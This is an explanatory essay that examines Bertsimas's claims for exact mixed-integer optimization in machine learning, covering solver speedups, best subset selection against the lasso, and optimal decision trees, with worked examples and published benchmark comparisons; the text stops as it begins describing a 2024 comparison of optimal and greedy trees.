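# Dimitris Bertsimas's case for exact optimization in machine learning

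## What Bertsimas and Dunn claim

Dimitris Bertsimas is a professor of operations research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Operations research uses mathematical optimization to make decisions, such as how to schedule flights or where to put warehouses. Optimizing means finding the choice that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible. Bertsimas argues that the tools of operations research can now solve central problems in machine learning exactly, or nearly so, where researchers have settled for approximate methods. Bertsimas and Dunn (2019) make this argument most fully in the book *Machine learning under a modern optimization lens*. Jack Dunn developed part of its material in an MIT doctoral dissertation.

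To fit a model to n examples, each with inputs xᵢ and a known outcome yᵢ, a machine learning program picks the parameters θ that minimize the total loss Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)), where f is the model's prediction and L measures the error of each prediction. This is easy for ordinary linear regression but gets hard when some of the choices are all-or-nothing, such as which measurements a regression may use or which test a decision tree applies first. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 measurements out of 100. Many problems of this sort are NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

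Practitioners therefore use heuristics, procedures that usually give a good solution but do not show how far it is from the best one. Bertsimas counts the lasso and CART as heuristics. The lasso selects variables for a regression by penalizing large coefficients, and CART grows a decision tree one split at a time. He proposes replacing them with mixed-integer optimization (MIO), which minimizes or maximizes a function when some variables must be whole numbers, often 0 or 1. For example, a variable might equal 1 if the regression uses a certain measurement and 0 if it does not. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) gives the general form as minimizing αᵀQα + αᵀa subject to Aα ≤ b, where α is the list of unknowns, some of them restricted to 0 or 1, and Q, a, A and b come from the data.

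Three claims for this approach appear on the book's cover and again in *Develop More Accurate Machine Learning Models with MIP* (Bertsimas and Zhuo, 2020): a computer can find solutions to central machine-learning problems in seconds or minutes, it can certify that they are optimal in minutes or hours, and the solutions "outperform classical heuristic approaches in out-of-sample experiments", meaning that they predict better on data not used to fit them.

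These claims can fail separately. A good heuristic can find an excellent solution in seconds, so speed alone is no argument for MIO. An exact solver adds a proof that the solution is optimal. That proof does not guarantee accuracy on new cases, because the solver minimizes error on the data in hand, and a model that follows those data too closely picks up their noise and predicts new cases worse. In an editorial in *Machine Learning and Optimization* from the same year as the book, Bertsimas (2019) was more cautious about accuracy than the book's cover is. He described one of his MIO papers as part of an investigation into "the degree to which" such methods improve on statistical ones.

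### How a solver proves that an answer is the best

MIO solvers are based on a search method called branch and bound. Suppose a firm has $10 million to spend on three projects. Project A costs $6 million and returns $13 million, B costs $5 million and returns $10 million, and C costs $5 million and returns $9 million. The firm must fund each project in full or not at all. A greedy heuristic first picks the project with the highest return per dollar, which is A. The remaining $4 million can't cover B or C, so the heuristic stops with a return of $13 million.

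Branch and bound begins by dropping the whole-number rule. If the firm could buy fractions of projects, it would take all of A and four-fifths of B, for a return of $21 million. No real plan can beat this, since every real plan is also allowed in the relaxed problem. The solver now has a solution worth $13 million and a bound of $21 million, and the $8 million difference is the optimality gap. To shrink the gap, the solver branches, which means it splits the problem in two on a single yes-or-no choice and relaxes each part again.

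| Step | Best plan so far | Bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax the whole problem, starting from the greedy plan | 13 | 21 | 8 |
| Split on A. Without A, the firm can afford B and C, for 19. With A, it can get at most 21 | 19 | 21 | 2 |
| Keep A and split on B. With B, the plan is over budget. Without B, it returns at most 20.2 | 19 | 20.2 | 1.2 |
| Keep A, leave out B and split on C. With C, the plan is over budget. Without C, it returns 13 | 19 | 19 | 0 |

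The solver found the best plan at the first split, and the rest of the search went to proving that no other plan was better. Bertsimas and colleagues report the same pattern on their problems with the most variables, where finding near-optimal solutions took minutes and proving optimality took hours. A search that stops early is still useful. After the first split, for example, the firm would know that its $19 million plan was within $2 million of the best possible.

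The method saves time by pruning. If the bound on plans that include A had been 18, the solver could have discarded all of them without examining them, because it already had a plan worth 19. With 30 projects, discarding one side of the first split rules out more than 500 million combinations.

Tighter bounds allow more pruning. Solvers tighten them partly by adding cutting planes, which are constraints that every whole-number plan obeys but some fractional plans violate. A and B together cost $11 million, so no plan can contain both. If a, b and c are the fractions of each project that the firm takes, then a + b ≤ 1, and for the same reason a + c ≤ 1. The return is now at most 13a + 10(1 − a) + 9(1 − a), or 19 − 6a, which is at most 19. These two constraints lower the bound from 21 to 19, and the solver doesn't need to branch.

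### The speedup argument

Bertsimas and colleagues say statisticians did not adopt MIO earlier because they formed a low opinion of it in the 1970s and 1980s, when it was deserved, and did not revise it as solvers improved. Robert Bixby, a developer of commercial solvers, supports this account in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). He writes that the codes of the 1970s raised "totally unrealistic expectations" and that their basic algorithms then stayed much the same until the late 1990s. By then theorists had produced thirty years of work on cutting planes and related ideas, but vendors had used almost none of it. In 1998 the developers of the solver CPLEX put as much of this work as they could into one release, which ran about ten times as fast as the previous one.

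In the 2016 *Annals of Statistics* version of their paper, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder estimated that solver software sped up by a factor of about 780,000 from 1991 to 2015 and hardware by about 570,000, for a combined factor of about 450 billion. Their 2015 draft gave 580,000 and 320,000, for a total of 200 billion. By 2020, Bertsimas and Zhuo had put the factors at 1.7 million and 1.6 million and the total at 2.2 trillion, although the two factors multiply to 2.7 trillion.

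The software factor starts from a test that Bixby ran in 2007. He ran twelve successive versions of CPLEX on 1,892 real-world problems, using identical machines and stopping any run that reached 30,000 seconds. He then computed the average ratio of solution times for each pair of neighboring versions and multiplied the ratios together, which gave a "projected" gain of more than 29,000-fold. Later gains by the solver Gurobi account for the rest of the software factor.

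Comparing the oldest and newest versions directly gives a far smaller speedup. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the same two endpoints, CPLEX 1.2 and CPLEX 11, and found an average speedup of 67.9. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the time limit, because a problem that would have taken the 1991 code years is counted as taking 30,000 seconds. Lodi also found that the old version solved 15.0% of the problems within the limit and the new one 67.1%, a result that is harder to distort.

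*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) adds that Bixby's benchmark came from the head of a solver company, who had a reason to show large progress, but judges that the time limit makes the estimate conservative. Koch and colleagues compared the best solvers of about 2001 with the best of 2020. On one set of problems, the speedup ranged from 37 to more than 8,000 depending on the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems. On problems that both generations could solve, they estimate that software became about 50 times faster and hardware about 20 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 1,000. They give more weight to the 149 of 240 benchmark problems that no old solver could solve within a day on a modern computer. The new solvers solved those in 104 seconds on average. The improvement in solvers is therefore real, though the multiplier in the billions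 means little.

The argument has another gap because the speedup factors come from problems with linear objectives, while least-squares regression has a quadratic one. Bertsimas and colleagues say that the speedups for quadratic problems are similar but give no measurements.

The hardware factor is the weaker of the two. It compares the peak speeds of leading supercomputers, and few statisticians fit regressions on those. Koch and colleagues measured a factor of 20 for desktop machines about two decades apart. Even a computer 570,000 times as fast could check every combination for only about 19 more yes-or-no variables in the same time, because each extra variable doubles the number of combinations and 2¹⁹ is about 524,000. To handle hundreds of variables, a solver has to skip nearly all the combinations by pruning.

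The gains varied greatly between problems in the tests by Koch and colleagues. On one problem, the old solver on an old computer took 32 hours and 28,354 subproblems, while a new solver on a new computer finished in under three seconds without branching. On another, better software cut the number of subproblems only from about 467,000 to 193,000, and the combined gain from software and hardware was 57-fold.

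### Tractable in practice

None of this progress changes the worst case. Bertsimas and colleagues say they cannot guarantee polynomial running times for choosing the best variables in a regression, since no method can unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They instead call a method tractable if it can solve problems as large as those that come up in practice, quickly enough for the use at hand. An overnight run is acceptable for a hospital that builds a risk score once, but not for a website that refits its model every few minutes.

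This is a sensible standard for applied work, but it is weaker than a polynomial-time guarantee, which covers every future dataset. Practical tractability has been shown only for the datasets that someone has tried. Small problems can still be very hard. *Operational Research* (2023) gives the example of "market split" problems, which proved especially difficult for standard solvers. Koch and colleagues list five problems from a 2003 benchmark collection that remained unsolved in 2022 despite substantial effort. Bertsimas can fairly reply that the usual heuristics offer no such guarantee either, and that a solver which runs out of time at least reports its optimality gap. A reported gap of 1% is more helpful than one of 60%.

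### The book and its reception

Practical tractability is one of several principles that Bertsimas and Dunn state for the book. Another is that "NP-hardness is an opportunity", by which they seem to mean that other researchers avoid problems labeled NP-hard and so leave good ones open. They also hold that interpretability matters in real applications, and that prediction is only a step toward the final aim of prescription (recommending what to do).

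One of the two more provocative principles is that machine learning belongs with optimization and not with probability theory, since data are real and "models only exist in our imagination". This is in tension with the accuracy claim. The usual reason to expect a fitted model to work on new data is that old and new data come from the same probability distribution, and optimization by itself does not replace that assumption.

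The other is that optimization has "a significant edge over randomization". Bertsimas gave an example in a webinar listed by the National Institute of Statistical Sciences, *Machine Learning under a Modern Optimization Lens* (2021). Analysts normally split their data at random into one part for fitting the model and one for checking it. Bertsimas instead chooses the split by robust optimization, which guards against the worst case in a specified set. He reports that this gives regression models lower prediction error and more stable coefficients.

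The book has seven parts. The first two cover regression, including robust and sparse versions, and then classification and regression trees. Part III covers prescriptive methods, and Part IV compares optimization with randomization in areas such as the design of experiments. Part V covers filling in missing data and clustering, and Part VI covers matrix problems. Part VII reverses the approach and uses machine learning to make optimization more interpretable.

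INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, gave the book its 2021 Lanchester Prize for the best contribution to the field in English. Its announcement, *Celebrating outstanding member accomplishments with prestigious awards* (2021), credits the book's approach with better out-of-sample performance. The prize is a high honor, but it comes from Bertsimas's own discipline, and the people whose methods he criticizes are mostly statisticians and computer scientists. Bertsimas and Dunn also have a commercial stake. Dunn co-founded Interpretable AI, which sells software built on these methods, and Bertsimas and Zhuo gave their 2020 presentation under the company's name.

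The statistician Yuling Yao reviewed the book on Andrew Gelman's blog. Yao enjoyed it and accepted that its tree algorithm is fast and scalable, but objected that when several different trees separate the data perfectly, the optimizer can report only one. A certificate proves that no tree scores better, but many others may score just as well and make different predictions on new cases. Yao, a Bayesian, would rather average over the plausible trees. Readers of the blog were more doubtful about the book's theorem that a deep enough tree can match a neural network. They suspected that such a tree might have to be exponentially large, in which case nobody could interpret it.

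## Sparse regression and the dispute over the lasso

Bertsimas first made his case on regression, and statisticians have tested it most thoroughly there. The problem, called best subset selection, is to find the k variables, out of p candidates, whose linear regression best fits the data from n cases. Let y be the list of outcomes, X the table of measurements with one column per variable, and β the list of coefficients. The task is then to minimize ½‖y − Xβ‖² subject to ‖β‖₀ ≤ k. Here ‖y − Xβ‖² is the sum of squared errors, and ‖β‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients. The standard software for this, a package called leaps, could handle about 30 variables.

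Bertsimas and colleagues turned the problem into an MIO by giving each coefficient βᵢ a switch zᵢ that equals 0 or 1. They required −Mzᵢ ≤ βᵢ ≤ Mzᵢ and allowed at most k switches to equal 1. A coefficient must therefore be zero if its switch is 0, but can take any value between −M and M if its switch is 1.

If M is smaller than the largest coefficient in the best solution, the solver may return the wrong answer. If M is far too large, the solver's bounds become weak. With M = 100, a coefficient of 1 requires a switch value of only 0.01 in the relaxed problem, which can then use nearly every variable. Its bound is therefore of little use in judging models with k variables. Bertsimas and colleagues estimate M from the data.

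They also give the solver a warm start from a fast method that repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error and sets all but the k largest to zero. With this start, the solver found provably optimal subsets in minutes for datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of variables. In their simulations, best subset selection predicted better than the lasso and forward stepwise selection, a greedy method that adds one variable at a time.

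### Scoring subsets without M

Bertsimas and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression*, got rid of M. They added a ridge penalty, ‖β‖²/2γ, which pulls all the coefficients toward zero, more strongly when γ is small. Once the variables are fixed, a standard formula gives the best coefficients. Substituting that formula into the objective leaves a function of the switches alone, which they write as s:

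c(s) = ½Yᵀ(I + γΣsⱼXⱼXⱼᵀ)⁻¹Y

Here Y is the list of outcomes, Xⱼ is the column of data for variable j, and I is the identity matrix. An equivalent version of the formula requires inverting only a k-by-k matrix instead of an n-by-n one, which cuts the work from about n³ operations to about k³ + nk.

The function c is convex, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl. A plane that touches the bowl at one point therefore lies on or below it everywhere else. The algorithm uses such planes as cutting planes:

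1. Start with a good subset, and compute its loss c(s) and the slope of c there. The slope for variable j is −(γ/2)(Xⱼᵀr)², where r is the part of the outcome that the current regression leaves unexplained. It is steepest for the variables most closely related to r.
2. Add the plane that touches c at this subset.
3. Use an MIO solver to find the subset where the highest of the planes so far is lowest. No subset can have a loss below that value.
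4. Compute the true loss of the new subset. If it equals the bound, the subset is optimal. If not, go back to step 2.

Suppose there are three orthonormal variables, meaning they are uncorrelated and scaled to length 1. Least squares gives them coefficients of 3, 1 and 0.5, and together they explain the outcome completely. Let γ = 1 and k = 1, and start with variable 2, which is a poor choice.

| Subset | True loss | First plane (touches at variable 2) | Second plane (touches at variable 1) | Bound from both |
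|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 2.875 | 0.5 | 2.875 | 2.875 |
| Variable 2 | 4.875 | 4.875 | 3.5 | 4.875 |
| Variable 3 | 5.0625 | 4.875 | 3.875 | 4.875 |
| None | 5.125 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The first plane is lowest at variable 1, so the algorithm tries variable 1 next and finds a loss of 2.875. After the second plane, the lowest bound is also 2.875, which proves that variable 1 is the best choice. The algorithm never has to compute the true loss of variable 3 or of the empty model, but in the worst case it needs exponentially many planes.

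### The 529-second result

Bertsimas and Van Parys ran the algorithm on simulated data with 100,000 cases and 100,000 variables, of which 10 mattered. There are about 3 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 10 variables from that many. The algorithm found the best subset and proved it optimal in 529 seconds. The lasso took 885 seconds in glmnet, the standard software for it.

This is an impressive feat of computation, but the data were very easy. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the noise. Bertsimas and Van Parys report its square root, which was 20, so the SNR was 400 and a perfect model would explain 99.75% of the variance. The variables were almost uncorrelated, and the algorithm was given the correct k, 10. Both methods picked the right variables, so the exact one had no advantage in accuracy. Bertsimas and Van Parys acknowledge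 that glmnet computed a series of models with different penalties in its running time, while their algorithm computed one.

A smaller experiment, with 2,000 variables and the same SNR, provides better evidence for exact methods. The exact method recovered all 10 relevant variables from about 120 cases, while the lasso needed about 180. With fewer than 120 cases, however, the exact method became impractically slow, and it proved optimality quickly only where the data made the answer clear. Theory suggests that the best subset is already informative at about 50 cases, so between about 50 and 120 cases it would be worth having, but the algorithm can't find it in reasonable time.

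### Testing at realistic noise levels

Robert Tibshirani, who introduced the lasso in 1996, found the 2016 results surprising, as did Trevor Hastie and Ryan Tibshirani, and the three set out to check them. Their first objection, in the 2017 preprint *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise, or Lasso?*, was to the noise levels. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder had used signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) from about 2 to 10. A model can explain at most SNR/(1 + SNR) of the variance, so an SNR of 1 allows 50% and an SNR of 6 allows 86%. Hastie and the Tibshiranis write that 20% is more typical of noisy observational data, that 50% is rare, and that 86% is "unheard of".

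They repeated the simulations with ten SNRs from 0.05 to 6, varying the number of cases and variables, the correlations and the pattern of true coefficients. They tuned every method on a separate validation set. They also added the relaxed lasso, which uses the lasso to select variables and then takes a weighted average of the lasso's coefficients and the least-squares coefficients for the same variables. They chose the weight using the validation set.

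The lasso predicted better at low signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) and best subset selection at high ones. In one set of runs with 500 cases and 100 variables, the two methods predicted equally well at an SNR of about 0.42. With 100 cases and 10 variables, they did so at about 1.22. With 1,000 variables, best subset selection often failed to overtake the lasso even at an SNR of 6. The relaxed lasso did best overall, matching or beating the other methods in nearly every setting.

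Forward stepwise selection did about as well as best subset selection. It had done badly in the 2016 paper because its number of steps was chosen with AIC, a formula that penalizes larger models, while the other methods were tuned on validation data. The similar results weaken the claim that exact solutions predict better, because forward stepwise selection is the kind of greedy heuristic that Bertsimas wants to replace.

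The solver, Gurobi, was limited to three minutes for each subset size. For 50 subset sizes, it took about two hours with 100 variables and up to 2.4 hours with 1,000. The lasso took less than 0.02 seconds and forward stepwise selection less than a second. Gurobi certified an average of 17.55 of the 50 solutions as optimal with 100 variables, but only 1.61 with 1,000, one of them the trivial case of a single variable.

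The time limit is a fair objection to some of these results. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder had allowed 15 minutes per subset size for problems with 100 variables and 66 minutes for the largest ones, and Hastie and colleagues concede that more time might have helped best subset selection at high SNRs. But the time limit can't explain the results at low SNRs. With 10 variables, Gurobi found the optimal model for every subset size in a total of 3.43 seconds, and the lasso still predicted better when the data were noisy.

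The final version, *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?* (2020), was somewhat more favorable to best subset selection. It reports that best subset selection beat forward stepwise selection in certain high-SNR cases, but beat the lasso only at "very high" SNRs. It also reports that the relaxed lasso did "nearly as well" as best subset selection at high SNRs.

### Why the lasso can beat the optimum

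Bertsimas calls the lasso a heuristic, which suggests that its purpose is to find the best subset and that it sometimes fails. Hastie and colleagues accept this description for data without noise, when the aim is to find the sparsest exact solution. They reject it for noisy data because, unlike best subset selection, the lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

Best subset selection and the lasso give different results for the earlier example of three orthonormal variables with least-squares coefficients of 3, 1 and 0.5. Without a ridge penalty, best subset selection with k = 1 leaves the largest coefficient unchanged and sets the others to zero, giving (3, 0, 0). The lasso minimizes ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁, where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. When the variables are orthonormal, it moves each least-squares coefficient toward zero by λ, stopping at zero, so λ = 0.8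 gives (2.2, 0.2, 0). Best subset selection can't produce this result for any k, because it doesn't shrink the coefficients it keeps.

Which answer is better depends on the true coefficients. If they are (3, 0, 0), best subset selection is exactly right and the lasso has a squared error of 0.68. If they are (2, 0.3, 0) and noise inflated the estimates, best subset selection has a squared error of 1.09 and the lasso has one of 0.05. Large estimates are often large partly by chance, and shrinking them helps more when there is more noise.

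Searching through many subsets makes overfitting worse, since the winning subset is likely to be one that fits the noise. Statisticians measure this flexibility by the effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of parameters a method in effect fits. For the lasso, this equals the average number of variables it selects, but for best subset selection it can be far more than k, the number of variables selected.

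The relaxed lasso can behave like either method. In the example, raising λ to 1.5 leaves only the first variable. Putting all the weight on least squares then restores its coefficient to 3, the same answer as best subset selection, while putting all the weight on the lasso keeps the shrinkage.

### The 2020 exchange

*Statistical Science* published the paper by Hastie and the Tibshiranis in 2020 alongside a new one from Bertsimas's group, with comments from other researchers and a rejoinder from each side. By then Bertsimas had also moved away from pure best subset selection. *Sparse regression* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2019) uses the version with the ridge (ℓ2) penalty, partly because the penalty reduces the effect of noise. Both sides now recommended methods that select variables and shrink coefficients.

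The new paper focused on whether each method finds the right variables, which matters to a biologist looking for relevant genes even if it makes little difference to predictions. At least 80% of the variables selected by lasso-based methods were false discoveries, meaning they had no real effect. For MCP and SCAD, two penalties that shrink large coefficients less than the lasso does, the figure was around 15–30%. When noise was low, the exact method's false discovery rate fell toward zero as the number of cases grew.

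George (2020), in *Modern Variable Selection in Action*, gives a more mixed account of the same experiments. The exact method had the fewest false discoveries at all three noise levels (SNRs of 6, 1 and 0.05), but when k was not given in advance, it missed more true variables than the lasso-type methods did. It predicted best in many comparisons at low and medium noise. At high noise, MCP and SCAD seemed to do better, though the error bars were wide. Another test used outcomes simulated from the real gene data of 1,145 lung cancer patients. As the SNR rose, MCP, which provides no certificate of optimality, became the most accurate method and had the fewest false discoveries.

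These experiments also provide little evidence about the value of certificates of optimality, because Bertsimas and colleagues stopped the solver after 60 seconds on regression problems, whether or not it had proved its solution optimal. The exact method's low false discovery rate may well come from its strict limit on the number of variables, which a good heuristic could also impose.

Rahul Mazumder, a coauthor of the 2016 paper, says in *Discussion of "Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?"* (2020) that models in marketing and retail often explain 70% to more than 90% of the variance, and that high signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) also occur in spectroscopy and image processing. He adds that SNR alone does not show how hard a problem is. With 20 cases and 1,000 variables, the lasso explains only about 2% of the variance even at an SNR of 6.

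In *Rejoinder* (2020), Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani accept the second point. They reply to the first that people rarely use linear models for high-SNR problems such as image classification, and would probably prefer neural networks or boosted trees. This is true of images but doesn't address Mazumder's retail examples. Mazumder agrees that pure best subset selection predicts poorly when the signal is weak, and recommends adding a penalty that shrinks the coefficients.

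His own software for this, L0Learn, produced some of the best evidence for sparse models. On a dataset of Amazon reviews with about 175,000 variables, the lasso used 256 variables and L0Learn used 37, and L0Learn's error was about 1% higher. On US census data, the lasso used 222 and L0Learn used 15, and L0Learn's error was about 1% lower. L0Learn was also faster than glmnet on both datasets. A model with 15 variables is much easier to check and explain than one with 222. But L0Learn is a heuristic. It improves a solution by making small changes to the set of variables and does not prove that the result is optimal.

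The two sides also disagreed about speed. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys had written that their exact method took "only one or two orders of magnitude" more time than the alternatives. Three other commentators, Sarwar, Sauk and Sahinidis, objected that this seemed to compare one exact solution with the lasso's full series of models. Hastie and colleagues agreed and, multiplying by the roughly 100 models in the series, put the difference at three or four orders of magnitude. That estimate may be a little high, because the cutting planes computed for one value of k remain valid for others and can save time there. But the objection is basically right, since in practice analysts don't know k in advance and have to try many values.

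Hastie and colleagues also reported that some commentators had trouble reproducing the results of Bertsimas's group exactly. They reran an experiment from Chen, Taeb and Bühlmann's *A Look at Robustness and Stability of ℓ1- versus ℓ0-Regularization* (2020), replacing the ordinary lasso with the relaxed lasso. The relaxed lasso selected far fewer false variables than the ordinary lasso, and at low SNRs it was still better than best subset selection at finding the true ones. The 80% false discovery rate is therefore more a problem with the ordinary lasso than with the version its defenders now recommend.

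Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2020), in *Rejoinder*, call the relaxed lasso "an effective and tractable alternative" that corrects the lasso's faults in selecting variables. They credit the lasso's success more to its robustness to errors in the data than to its sparsity. They also argue that MIO is useful even if it doesn't predict better, because an analyst can require several properties at once, such as few variables and little correlation between them. If no model has them all, the solver can prove it, whereas a penalty like the lasso's provides no such proof.

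### Later exact solvers

Mazumder notes that the very large problems solved by Bertsimas and Van Parys usually had weakly correlated variables and a generous ridge penalty. With Hussein Hazimeh and Ali Saab, he built L0BnB, a branch-and-bound solver designed only for sparse regression. It computes its bounds with fast coordinate-by-coordinate updates like those glmnet uses for the lasso. On some problems it was more than 3,600 times as fast as the best general MIO methods. It also solved a real problem with about 10 million variables to proven optimality within minutes, though with few cases and a small k.

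Jiachang Liu and colleagues followed in 2023 with OKRidge, another specialized solver for sparse regression with a ridge penalty. In 2025 Liu, Soroosh Shafiee and Andrea Lodi published a faster way to compute the bounds. Their method can run on graphics processors and also covers models such as logistic regression. *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection* (2026) extends the approach to Bayesian models that draw on expert knowledge, but its experiments were unfinished when it appeared.

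In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee and colleagues, including Bertsimas, also used sparse selection to find small sets of language-model neurons whose activity indicates a particular feature of the text, such as its language.

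## Decision trees optimized as a whole

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree for a heart clinic might first split patients by whether they are over 60, then split the older ones by blood pressure and the younger ones by smoking. Each path ends in a leaf, which predicts the most common outcome among the training cases that reached it. The depth of the tree is the largest number of questions on any path. People can read a small tree and check its reasoning, but they usually give up accuracy to do so. Dunn's dissertation, *Optimal trees for prediction and prescription* (2018), notes that single trees typically can't match the accuracy of methods such as random forests, which combine many trees, and names greedy training as a key reason.

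### Why greedy splitting can fail

Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced CART in 1984. CART starts with all the training cases in one group and tries every question of the form "is feature j below b?" It keeps the question that splits the cases into the two purest groups, then repeats this within each group. When the tree is fully grown, CART prunes the splits that improve accuracy too little to justify the added complexity.

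CART usually measures purity by the Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group in which a share p belongs to one of two classes. Counting errors would not work as well, because many useful splits leave the number of errors unchanged. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are ill, and a question separates 50 healthy patients from a group of 50 that contains all 20 ill ones. Predicting the majority class, "healthy", in each group makes 20 errors, the same as before the split. But the average impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.24, so the split improves CART's measure.

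Impurity can also be misleading. Suppose patients fall ill if they take exactly one of two drugs, but not if they take neither or both, and that all four combinations are equally common. Logicians call this pattern an exclusive-or. Splitting on either drug produces two groups that are each half ill, so the impurity stays at 0.5. Yet a tree of depth 2 that splits on both drugs classifies every patient correctly.

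With only these two features, CART could still succeed if it made a split that seemed useless and kept splitting. But if the data also contain 20 irrelevant features, one of them will probably look slightly better than either drug by chance. CART will then split on that feature first and never revise the split. If the depth limit is 2, each path has only one split left, and the tree can do little better than random guessing.

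### The 2017 formulation

Breiman and colleagues knew that their trees were not the best possible, but thought that finding the best one was infeasible with the computers of the time. In 2017 Bertsimas and Dunn proposed the optimal classification tree (OCT), which uses MIO to choose all the splits together. The user sets a maximum depth D, which allows up to 2ᴰ − 1 splits and 2ᴰ leaves. The main unknowns are:

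- aⱼₜ, which equals 1 if split t uses feature j
- bₜ, the threshold for split t
- dₜ, which equals 1 if the tree uses split t at all
- zᵢₗ, which equals 1 if case i ends up in leaf l

The solver minimizes (1/L̂) Σ Lₗ + α Σ dₜ, where Lₗ is the number of errors in leaf l, L̂ is the number of errors from always predicting the most common class, Σ dₜ is the number of splits, and α is the penalty for each split. This penalty makes later pruning unnecessary. In the example of the two drugs, a tree with no splits scores 1 and the perfect tree, which has three splits, scores 3α, so the solver returns the perfect tree whenever α is below 1/3, even though the first split alone does not reduce the number of errors.

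Further constraints make each case follow the splits. The method first scales every feature to between 0 and 1. If leaf l is to the right of split t, the solver must satisfy aₜᵀxᵢ ≥ bₜ − (1 − zᵢₗ). When zᵢₗ is 1, case i must be at or above the threshold. When zᵢₗ is 0, the constraint has no effect, because no threshold is above 1. This is the same device as the constant M in best subset selection, and it also produces weak bounds.

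The variables zᵢₗ make the problem large, since a tree of depth D needs n·2ᴰ of them for n cases. With 1,000 cases, that means 4,000 variables at depth 2 and 16,000 at depth 4. Bertsimas and Dunn found good trees within minutes for thousands of cases and depths up to 4, but progress was slower beyond that.

The solver took longer to prove a tree optimal than to find it. On a dataset of 178 wines with 13 features, it needed 270 seconds to find the best tree of depth 2 and another 1,360 seconds to prove it optimal. Starting the solver from CART's tree cut these times to 105 and 230 seconds. The optimal tree had about half the training error of CART's.

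A second version, OCT-H, allows each split to combine several features. Each split tests whether a weighted sum aₜᵀx is below bₜ, where the weights can be any numbers from −1 to 1, and the method penalizes each feature used. The split is a hyperplane, a flat boundary that can lie at any angle. A lender could then test whether an applicant's debts exceed half their income, which a tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate with a staircase-shaped boundary made of many splits.

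Bertsimas and Dunn report that OCT-H tends to be as easy to solve as OCT, which is surprising because OCT-H has far more splits to choose from. *Proper decision trees* (2025) shows that, for N cases and D features, the number of distinct single-feature splits grows in proportion to N × D, while the number of hyperplane splits grows like Nᴰ. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) finds the best single hyperplane by checking every set of D cases. With 100 cases and 10 features, there are at most about 1,000 single-feature splits to check, but 17 trillion sets of 10 cases. OCT-H is probably easy to solve in the sense of finding good trees quickly, not proving them optimal.

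### The benchmark on 53 datasets

Bertsimas and Dunn compared their trees with CART on 53 public datasets of up to several thousand cases. They also tried datasets with tens of thousands of cases, but finding good trees took too long. They randomly divided each dataset five times, each time using half for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing. At depths from 1 to 4, OCT was on average about 1–2 percentage points more accurate than CART on the test data, and OCT-H was 3–5 points more accurate.

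The solver usually had 30 minutes for each OCT problem, and up to two hours for larger datasets. It had 5–15 minutes for each OCT-H problem. Bertsimas and Dunn acknowledge that most of the resulting trees had no certificate of optimality. The benchmark therefore supports the claim about accuracy much more strongly than the claim about certificates.

Even the gain in accuracy doesn't come entirely from choosing the splits together. A tree of depth 1 has only one split, so a greedy method can't make a bad choice that hurts later splits. OCT still beat CART at that depth, because it minimized errors while CART minimized impurity. The comparison was also hard on CART at greater depths, since Bertsimas and Dunn grew its trees in full and then cut them down to the depth limit. Without that limit, CART did about as well as OCT:

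| Method | Largest depth | Average accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| CART, no depth limit | 10 | 80.7% |
| OCT | 4 | 80.4% |
| OCT-H | 2 | 81.0% |
| Random forest of 100 trees | not limited | 85.8% |

OCT's advantage is that it reaches a given accuracy with a smaller tree, which helps when someone has to read the tree but not when only accuracy matters. However, on 31 datasets with two or three classes and at most 25 features, OCT-H matched the accuracy of random forests (85.2% against 85.1%).

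### What "optimal" means in the book

By the time of the 2019 book, Bertsimas and Dunn had a much faster algorithm, but it is a local search, not an exact method. It starts from many random trees, improves each one through small changes to its splits until no such change helps, and keeps the best tree it has found. Sujichantararat's MIT thesis, *A Simulated Annealing Approach to Designing Optimal Decision Trees*, which Bertsimas supervised, states that this kind of search finds a locally optimal tree but does not guarantee a globally optimal one. *Optimal Control of Multiclass Fluid Queueing Networks* (2023) and *Optimal Control of Fluid Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) accordingly describe OCT as producing "near-optimal" trees.

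By Bertsimas's own standard, this algorithm is a heuristic, and it provides none of the certificates that the book's cover promises.

The local search is a very good heuristic, though. In *Strong Optimal Classification Trees*, Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos (2021) compared it with their own exact method on 240 problems, using 12 datasets, five random divisions of each, and tree depths from 2 to 5. The exact method proved its tree optimal on 143 problems. The local search found an equally good tree on 117 of those, usually within seconds, and a worse one on 26. Across all 240 problems, the exact method found the better tree 61 times, the local search did so 41 times, and they tied 138 times. The local search's wins all came on harder problems, where the exact method had not proved its tree optimal after an hour.

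### A larger test of optimal and greedy trees

The 2017 benchmark left open whether truly optimal trees predict better than greedy ones. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues tested this in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024), using STreeD, a fast exact solver, on 180 real datasets with 40 to about 89,000 cases. They converted each feature into at most ten yes-or-no features so that both methods had the same data.

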